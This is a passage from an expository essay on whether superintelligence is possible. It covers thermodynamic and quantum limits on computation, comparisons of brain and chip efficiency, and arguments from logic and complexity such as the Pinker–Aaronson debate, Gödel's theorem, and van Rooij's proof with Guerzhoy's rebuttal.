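Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was, the record of the old value has to go somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, the surroundings get warmer.

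Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, extend the limit from erasing information to learning it. They derive that a machine that reuses its memory can acquire and keep at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits about its environment per joule, the same ceiling as for erasing. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could in principle learn while giving off almost no heat, but blanking the memory beforehand takes work, and the limit applies again once that work is counted.

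They also give a worked example with two language models of the same family, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. They estimate that training the larger model took about 4.4 × 10^9 joules more. Its better predictions would save about 4.5 × 10^8 bits in compressing a billion tokens, a gain of about 0.1 bit per joule, which is some 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The figure is very rough, because compression is only a proxy for learning and doubling the length of the text would double the figure, but no realistic choice of text would close the gap.

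In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) multiplies the smallest number of irreversible operations a task requires by an overhead factor for real hardware. This gives a minimum power for any chosen measure of intelligence. Engineers can approach that minimum by wasting less energy or finding better algorithms. The formula can't be used to calculate the minimum for human-level thought, because nobody knows how many irreversible operations thinking requires.

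### Speed, memory and distance

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most

4E/h operations per second.

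In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass served as energy for computing, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and so run more slowly.

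Such a machine would resemble a nuclear explosion, with a plasma at over half a billion degrees as its memory. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considers a less extreme design, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and computes with electromagnetic forces. It could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second. Input and output would still be a problem. Reading 10^23 bits from memory one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take more than 3,000 years.

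In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used the uncertainty principle to derive a limit similar to Lloyd's, about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, but according to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, other physicists have largely disputed his treatment. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy. He argues that a firm limit on speed also requires limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. Gravity may lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it three orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for parallel computing and nine below for serial computing. Even the lower of these would be above 10^41, far above any estimate for the brain. Biological information processing generally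 runs far below the Margolus–Levitin limit, though *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) names photosynthesis as an exception.

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is much lower, about 2 × 10^31 bits. For comparison, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a study of how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy could support, puts the storage of the human cortex at roughly 10^15 bytes, or just under 10^16 bits.

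The speed of light limits how large a computer can be and still act as one unit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal can cross a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. However, it could not run at the speed of a modern chip and keep all its parts synchronised. At the clock rate of the H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, 2023). A very large, very fast machine therefore has to consist of many parts that work on their own most of the time, and it may resemble an organisation more than a single mind.

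### The brain compared with the newest chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. How many operations it performs depends on what counts as an operation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication) per second. Sharma uses 10^15 to 10^17, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) assumes 10^18. Low estimates count only the signals that pass between neurons, while higher ones add the processing inside each neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals.

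The newest AI chips already fall within Carlsmith's range. By Sharma's figures, NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, performs up to 5 × 10^16 operations per second at 4-bit precision. That is half of Carlsmith's upper figure and 5,000 times his lower one. The chip draws about 2,000 watts, about as much as a hundred human brains.

The next table compares energy efficiency. The brain's row divides Carlsmith's range by 20 watts.

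| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| El Capitan, a scientific supercomputer (64-bit) | 5.9 × 10^10 |
| AI chips in sustained use (Sharma's estimate) | about 10^12 |
| NVIDIA Rubin at its peak (4-bit) | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| Human brain | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Ceiling for conventional chips (Ho and colleagues, 4-bit) | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin (bit erasures) | 3.5 × 10^20 |

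The rows are only loosely comparable. In particular, one arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits, so the last row overstates how much arithmetic Landauer's limit would permit.

Sharma concludes that the brain is between about 30 and 3,000 times as efficient as AI chips in sustained use, but this depends on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If Carlsmith's lower estimate is right, the brain performs about half as many operations per joule as the chips. The popular claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers is therefore plausible but not established.

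These figures also suggest how much power a superintelligence might need. To do in one year what 30,000 experts do in ten, a machine would have to do the work of 300,000 brains at once. The brains themselves would need 6 megawatts. Chips that perform 10^12 operations per joule would need 3 megawatts if a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, 300 megawatts if it performs 10^15, and 30 gigawatts if it performs 10^17. Sharma treats a few hundred megawatts as the scale of one of today's largest planned data centres. Thirty gigawatts is about two-thirds of what all the world's data centres drew in 2024, so supplying it would be enormously expensive but physically possible. The chip estimates assume software that turns operations into expert thought as efficiently as a brain does.

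### How much better conventional chips can get

The number of operations a computer performs per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. Ho and colleagues estimate where this must stop for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They add up the two main energy costs of an operation, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

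E = QN + CLNV²

Q is the energy lost per transistor switch, N is the number of switches per operation, C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage. Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these, so Ho and colleagues give each a range. N, for example, ranges from 30 to 3,000 for a 4-bit operation. They then draw random values from the ranges many times and look at the spread of results.

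The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times better than the H100 after an adjustment for precision. Given the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues estimate that there is room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach a 50-fold gain around 2037, a 207-fold gain around 2043 and a 1,000-fold gain around 2049.

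Other estimates leave less room for improvement. A 2023 talk from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, put individual conventional CMOS devices only about ten times away from their limits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the long trend in efficiency is flattening as chips approach a floor of around 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation. That floor cannot hold for all arithmetic, because the Rubin chip at its peak uses about 40 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation.

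No conventional chip will come close to Landauer's limit, because its switches have to be reliable. Heat makes electrons jitter, and a switch that used only the energy Landauer's limit requires would keep flipping by accident. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for exact digital logic at about 100 kT per switch, some 140 times Landauer's limit. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so hardware designed for them could use less energy per switch.

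Much of the energy that chips waste today goes to things other than arithmetic. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, a 32-bit operation on a recent chip takes 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes about 1,300 picojoules. For a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, *Exstill* (2026) finds that the arithmetic needed to produce one token takes at least 0.89 millijoules with standard 8-bit circuits. Any energy a real chip uses beyond that goes into moving data, scheduling work or waiting.

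Rubin, one of the newest chips, has no higher peak efficiency per chip than its predecessor. Sharma attributes its advantage to faster memory and connections, which move data more efficiently. A more radical way to reduce data movement is to compute inside the memory, but results so far are mixed. In an independent test of one such product, some database operations took 11 to 20 percent less energy and others took 58 percent more.

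The energy ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices. If the chip were free, the total would fall only elevenfold. If it were also 207 times more efficient, the total would fall about 2,300-fold. Conventional hardware therefore could not achieve the millionfold fall in the cost of an AI job that Genewein and colleagues consider without better algorithms, which this ceiling does not limit.

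### Computing without erasing

Ho and colleagues leave out machines that work on different principles, including analogue and reversible computers. Reversible computing matters most for the physical limits, because Landauer's minimum energy requirement applies only to operations that destroy information.

An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, there is no way to tell whether the inputs were 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate keeps enough information about its inputs to undo the step. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to do any computation entirely in reversible steps. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, a battery could supply the energy for each step and recover nearly all of it.

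Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits, and Lloyd reports that they lose considerably less energy than conventional ones. But they need more memory, more steps and, above all, more time. The more slowly a circuit changes state, the less energy it loses, and Takahashi and Hayashi note that losing none would take infinitely long. Correcting errors also loses some energy, because the machine has to discard information about what went wrong.

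Reversible computing would still use energy, but it would replace the fixed minimum per operation with a tradeoff between energy, time and the amount of hardware. That would suit a large population of slow digital minds better than one very fast mind. Ho and colleagues judge that conventional chips would need a substantial redesign to work this way.

### How much heat the Earth can take

Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat, so on Earth the climate limits computing long before the speed limits of quantum mechanics do.

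The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If machines added heat equal to one percent of that, they would release 1.2 × 10^15 watts, about 60 times the roughly 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity now uses in total. Averaged over the planet's surface, that is about 2.4 watts per square metre, around 60 percent of the warming influence of a doubling of carbon dioxide. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about a quarter of one percent on the absolute scale, or roughly 0.7°C, to radiate the added heat. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air would probably raise the warming to nearly 2°C.

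If each mind used 20 watts, as the brain does, the same power could run about 60 trillion minds of human capacity, more than 7,000 for every person alive. If they counted as persons, the population would be sixty times the trillion in Bostrom's definition of a posthuman condition. Sharma assumes that current AI hardware performs 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, the same power could run 120 trillion minds if a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, or 12 billion, still more than the number of people alive, if it performs 10^17.

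Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to absorb heat will become the main limit on AI in the coming decades. That looks too early on present numbers. Data centres drew about 47 gigawatts in 2024, less than half a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The International Energy Agency expects their electricity use to grow from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, or nearly 15 percent a year. If that rate continued, data centres would draw power equal to one percent of absorbed sunlight near the end of this century. Electricity supply, money or carbon emissions would very likely limit growth sooner.

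Zhu and Zhu explain that the amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Coal, gas and nuclear power add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that the Earth has already received. Solar power can still add some heat, because dark panels on bright desert absorb sunlight that the sand would have reflected.

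Moving computers into orbit would spare the climate, but cooling them would still be difficult because heat can escape into a vacuum only by radiation. A gigawatt data centre would need a room-temperature radiator of about one square kilometre, giving off heat from both sides. Still, the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 300 billion times the one-percent figure. A civilisation that can build on a large scale in space could therefore use far more power than the heat limit allows on Earth.

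### Permitted, but not therefore near

The number of operations a chip performs doesn't measure intelligence, because a chip multiplying random numbers performs as many as one running the best available model. Sharma's conversion of computing power into brains therefore measures only capacity, and he notes that most data-centre computing serves video, processes payments and runs business software. Physics also doesn't fix the number of operations a given job requires. If better algorithms reduce it threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, ten years of progress would cut it by a factor of about 59,000 while every physical limit stayed the same. Carlsmith's range might therefore be far more than a well-designed mind needs, or far too little for any program that people manage to write.

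Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that machine intelligence would level off at or near the human level, at least for groups of AI systems working together. The physical limits support this view only in that they lie far above the brain. They don't show that anyone can design a machine that far exceeds the brain, or afford to build one. Genewein and colleagues also warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or upload a human brain, and Lloyd doesn't guarantee that engineers will ever reach his limits.

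The brain proves that matter can think, just as the Sun proves that fusion works. No law of physics forbids a fusion power station, and physicists have worked on one since the 1950s, with large budgets and a good theory of what they are trying to do. No fusion power station yet supplies a town with electricity.

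## Limits from logic, complexity and the meaning of intelligence

Someone can accept that physics allows machines far more powerful than the human brain and still think superintelligence impossible. The word may have no definite meaning. Logic may prevent any machine from knowing some truths, or learning to think like a person may take more computation than any machine could perform. Even a very clever machine would also have to act in a partly unpredictable world.

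### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote an essay on whether larger language models would lead to human-level AI, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it on his blog with a reply (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, 2022). Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He argues that definitions such as "smarter than humans in every way" are circular, because they leave "smarter" unexplained, and that others treat intelligence as a magical power to solve any problem. He prefers to define it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expects engineers to produce better and better gadgets but no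 all-purpose superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. Imagine a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, a few days later. If the mind is a form of computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of his brain could do this. Thousands of sped-up copies each of Einstein, John von Neumann and Jane Austen would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he uses the example to show that something would clearly count as superintelligent, which leaves only the engineering in doubt.

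Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction, and few people would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds. Speed also helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If a theory takes *n* bits to write down, there are 2^*n* candidates, so a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits longer (2^10 = 1,024), which is little more than one typed character. Aaronson answered that a blind search is a different example, because the simulated Einstein has all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

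Aaronson and Pinker resumed their debate in July, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, had pointed out that Pinker defends *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to perform similarly across different mental tests. If *g* measures something real, a machine might have far more of it. Pinker replied that *g* describes differences between people and explains no more about the mind than a total pentathlon score explains about the body. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's powers and would recognise them if they saw them, but people imagined the list, and no single physiology supplies everything on it.

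Aaronson took this as a change of position. A perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics rules out, unlike a square circle, which is incoherent. If people could recognise a superintelligence, the idea is coherent, and the dispute is about whether anyone can build one. He added that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have dismissed the computer in the same way, as an imaginary device that somehow plays music, stores books, keeps a calendar and does difficult sums.

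Aaronson's argument about coherence is more convincing than Pinker's, at least if performance defines superintelligence, because a machine that performs well enough then qualifies whether it has one general faculty or ten thousand gadgets. Pinker is right, however, that success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. His expectation of separate gadgets now looks less plausible, because language models that began as text predictors also write software and prove theorems, although developers give them a lot of extra training for this work.

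### An average over all possible tasks

Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. In 2007 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a formal measure that starts, like Pinker's definition, from goals and environments. An agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its intelligence is its average success over every combination of environment and goal that a computer could simulate:

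Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable tasks μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in task μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task, so simpler tasks count for more.

Suppose there are only three tasks, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that is perfect at the hardest task but earns nothing on the others scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the available reward on each task scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. A chess program would do badly on the full measure for the same reason.

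The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how the world works and what earns reward, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. After each observation, it uses Bayes's rule to shift weight toward the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over the period it plans for. It explores without being told to, because an action that teaches it something useful raises the reward it can expect later. AIXI is best on average, but a specialised agent can beat it at a particular task.

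No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can identify those. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a machine either. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need so much that they are useless in practice.

Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues use the measure to place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuous scale with AIXI at the end. They acknowledge several weaknesses. Success averaged over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. The value of K depends on the programming language, which makes little difference in the limit but may matter in practice. And because AIXI is not computable, its own hypotheses exclude it, so it can't model itself as part of the world. Researchers proposed an extension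 in 2025 that addresses this last problem.

The measure is still a counterexample to the claim that every definition of general intelligence is circular or mystical. Human ability has no special place on the scale, and the mathematics does not cap scores at that level. The formula does not show how high a machine that people can afford to build could score.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that formal mathematics has limits. For any consistent system of axioms and rules that a machine can check and that covers basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the system does not prove G. If the system proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

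Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether any given program will eventually halt, which is a related limit. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if the prediction is that D will halt and halting otherwise. H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

Roger Penrose uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer can imitate the brain. Suppose some program could prove exactly what human mathematicians can prove. Mathematicians could see that the program's Gödel sentence G is true, but the program could not prove it. He concludes that no program captures what mathematicians do.

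The theorem establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To see that G itself is true, mathematicians would have to know that the system is consistent. Since the system is supposed to match their own abilities, they would have to know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. Penrose's argument needs this premise, which is doubtful. Even Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years deriving arithmetic from a system in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

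Without the premise, the theorem restricts people as much as machines. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a paper that applies incompleteness to language models working with proof checkers, accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it works as a finite formal system. The halting problem is also no easier for people. A short program can search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and halt if it finds one. Anyone who could always tell whether a program halts could settle at once whether such a number exists. Mathematicians have been trying to answer that question since 1742.

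A superintelligence could outperform human experts without being able to prove every truth. Like mathematicians, it could add a new axiom when the old ones don't settle a question, although the enlarged system would have its own unprovable sentence.

### Problems too large to solve exactly

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle would take far too long. In 3-SAT, for example, there are *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three variables. The task is to find values that meet all the conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. With 100 variables, a machine that checked a billion billion combinations per second would need about 40,000 years. With 300 variables, even Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need vastly longer than the age of the universe.

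Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. 3-SAT and many other problems are *NP-hard*, which means that if any one of them is tractable, so is a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, though nobody has proved it.

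These results are about the worst case. A particular 3-SAT problem may have a structure that makes it easy, and an approximate answer is often good enough. For example, finding the shortest delivery route through hundreds of towns is NP-hard, but if a detour is never shorter than the direct road, a fast method guarantees a route at most 50 percent longer than the best one. Human planners face the same worst cases and also use shortcuts, so a machine with better shortcuts would outperform them without solving the hardest cases.

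Some assumptions about hardness may also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with *n*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation by one of its internal models. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Anthropic also claims to have disproved the hypothesis, and the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thinks the result could affect about 50 of his papers. The claimed algorithm is faster than exponential search but still not tractable in the sense above. OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the checked version gives a slightly weaker time bound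 than the published paper, but that this bound would still refute the hypothesis. At the end of October, independent experts, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, had not finished their review.

### A claimed proof against learning human intelligence

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level intelligence by training a machine on data. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that such a machine is possible in principle, but they argue that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

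They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has unlimited access to perfect examples of how people behave in different situations. She may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. Dr. Ingenia only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), and she doesn't have to succeed every time. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

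The proof connects her task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. They are promised that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must determine which is true. Van Rooij and her co-authors cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable.

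They then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist. If none does, the labels are unpredictable.
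5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human in loose tests but fail rigorous ones.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on examples from any source that a fast program can sample, including sources with no connection to people. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the strange data that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

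Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

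Van Rooij and her co-authors regard their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. But they also made her task harder by letting the data come from anywhere. A defender might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including some whose results are very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that the written steps would make learning easier. People may also use only algorithms that the training data already describe. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved it.

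Even a repaired proof might not rule out superintelligence. A machine can outperform people without behaving like them, as chess programs do. Evolution also produced human intelligence without solving every possible learning problem, but it took billions of years, so it doesn't show that engineers can do the same in decades.

### Errors that no intelligence can remove

Some limits on prediction come from the world being predicted. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If these errors doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely would extend them by about 40. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements but could not make up for missing ones.

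Sometimes the missing information cannot be recovered. If a sender encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once, the encrypted text could stand for any message of that length. Without the key, a superintelligence could only guess the message from what it knows about the sender. Even AIXI makes mistakes while it learns which world it is in.

Experiments also take time. Aaronson's simulated Einstein, running at a thousand times human speed, would wait the equivalent of 19 years for the result of a one-week experiment. Pinker rightly concludes that making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. Slow experiments could also hold back the wider economy.

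Better thinking can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 weeks, or nearly 20 years. Testing a mixture made from half the samples rules out half of them at once, and repeating this with the remaining samples finds the contaminated one in ten weeks. The choice of experiment often matters more than the speed of the laboratory, though real research problems rarely divide this neatly.

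Human experts face these limits too, but seldom come close to them. Where they do, as in predicting a fair coin toss, a superintelligence could only match the experts, which is one reason its definition covers "virtually all" tasks rather than all. It could far outperform any human organisation on everything else and still be wrong about next month's weather.

### Is human ability a ceiling?

If some barrier held machines at or below the human level, their performance should level off there in one field after another. Mathematics is a good test because experts can check the results. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch had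 removed or corrected faulty problems in the meantime, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the gain.

In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems outperformed human experts even at persuasion, which depends on understanding people and might seem a safer human strength. The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

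Open problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model was given a straightforward query. The mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted the work for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that it was a disproof and saw the construction. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

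Other successes are harder to judge. Scientific American notes that one AI proof merely combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suspects that some problems are difficult partly because their reputation discourages people from working on them. Stephen Miller, also a mathematician, told Scientific American that an OpenAI paper on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces uses an argument he published in 2016 without crediting him. In September OpenAI claimed an even larger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins that OpenAI denies.

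The evidence is nevertheless enough to reject a general ceiling at the human level. One clear case of superhuman performance would refute the claim that machines can never exceed people at anything, and there are now many, some in fields that people long considered distinctively human. Other fields might still have a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models. For example, an employee can build on last month's experience without being retrained, but current models do this poorly.

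High scores on bounded tests don't show that these weaknesses are close to being solved. On a test, someone else has chosen the question, stated it clearly and made sure it has an answer, whereas researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when a project is failing and sustain a plan for years. Reports that models have solved open problems avoid some of these defects, but companies search the literature for problems their models can solve, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed.

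Bounded tests also set a much lower standard than the definition of superintelligence does. Beating a champion debater shows that a machine can outperform one expert at one task, not that it can outperform tens of thousands of experts in virtually every field. A test on which a model already scores near 100 percent can't measure how much further the model could improve.

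## Whether what is physically possible will be built

Neither physics nor logic seems to rule out superintelligence, but people don't build everything that is possible. Bostrom proposes that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the *technological completion conjecture*.

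The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day. It does not predict that people will build every possible machine or use every capability they have. The main reason to believe it is that progress in one field makes work in others easier. An international project spent 13 years and nearly $3 billion reading the first human genome, whereas a single laboratory can now read one in about a day for under $1,000. A capability that nobody considers a priority may eventually take so little effort that a small group can develop it.

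Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might depend on a technology that the laws of nature permit but that is too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. The conjecture applies only if research continues, so someone can accept it and still expect no superintelligence because they expect research to stop. It sets no deadline, so the fact that something hasn't been invented yet can't refute it. The case for it depends on how plausible these two exceptions are.

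### Studying machines that nobody can build yet

Applying the conjecture requires working out which technologies are possible before they exist. The engineer Eric Drexler developed a method for this, which he called "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering". A researcher designs a machine on paper and derives its properties from well-established physics, often with computer simulations. If the design works with a good margin for error, future technology can do at least that much. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him comparing this work to the first phase of ordinary engineering design. Here, though, the researcher wants a lower bound on what is possible rather than a plan for a factory.

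Drexler's example is the rocket. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, v_e is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with full and empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The full rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which leaves 12 percent of the launch weight for tanks, engines and cargo. Such a rocket is difficult but feasible to build. Nobody in 1903 had the metalworking or engineering skill to build one, and the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

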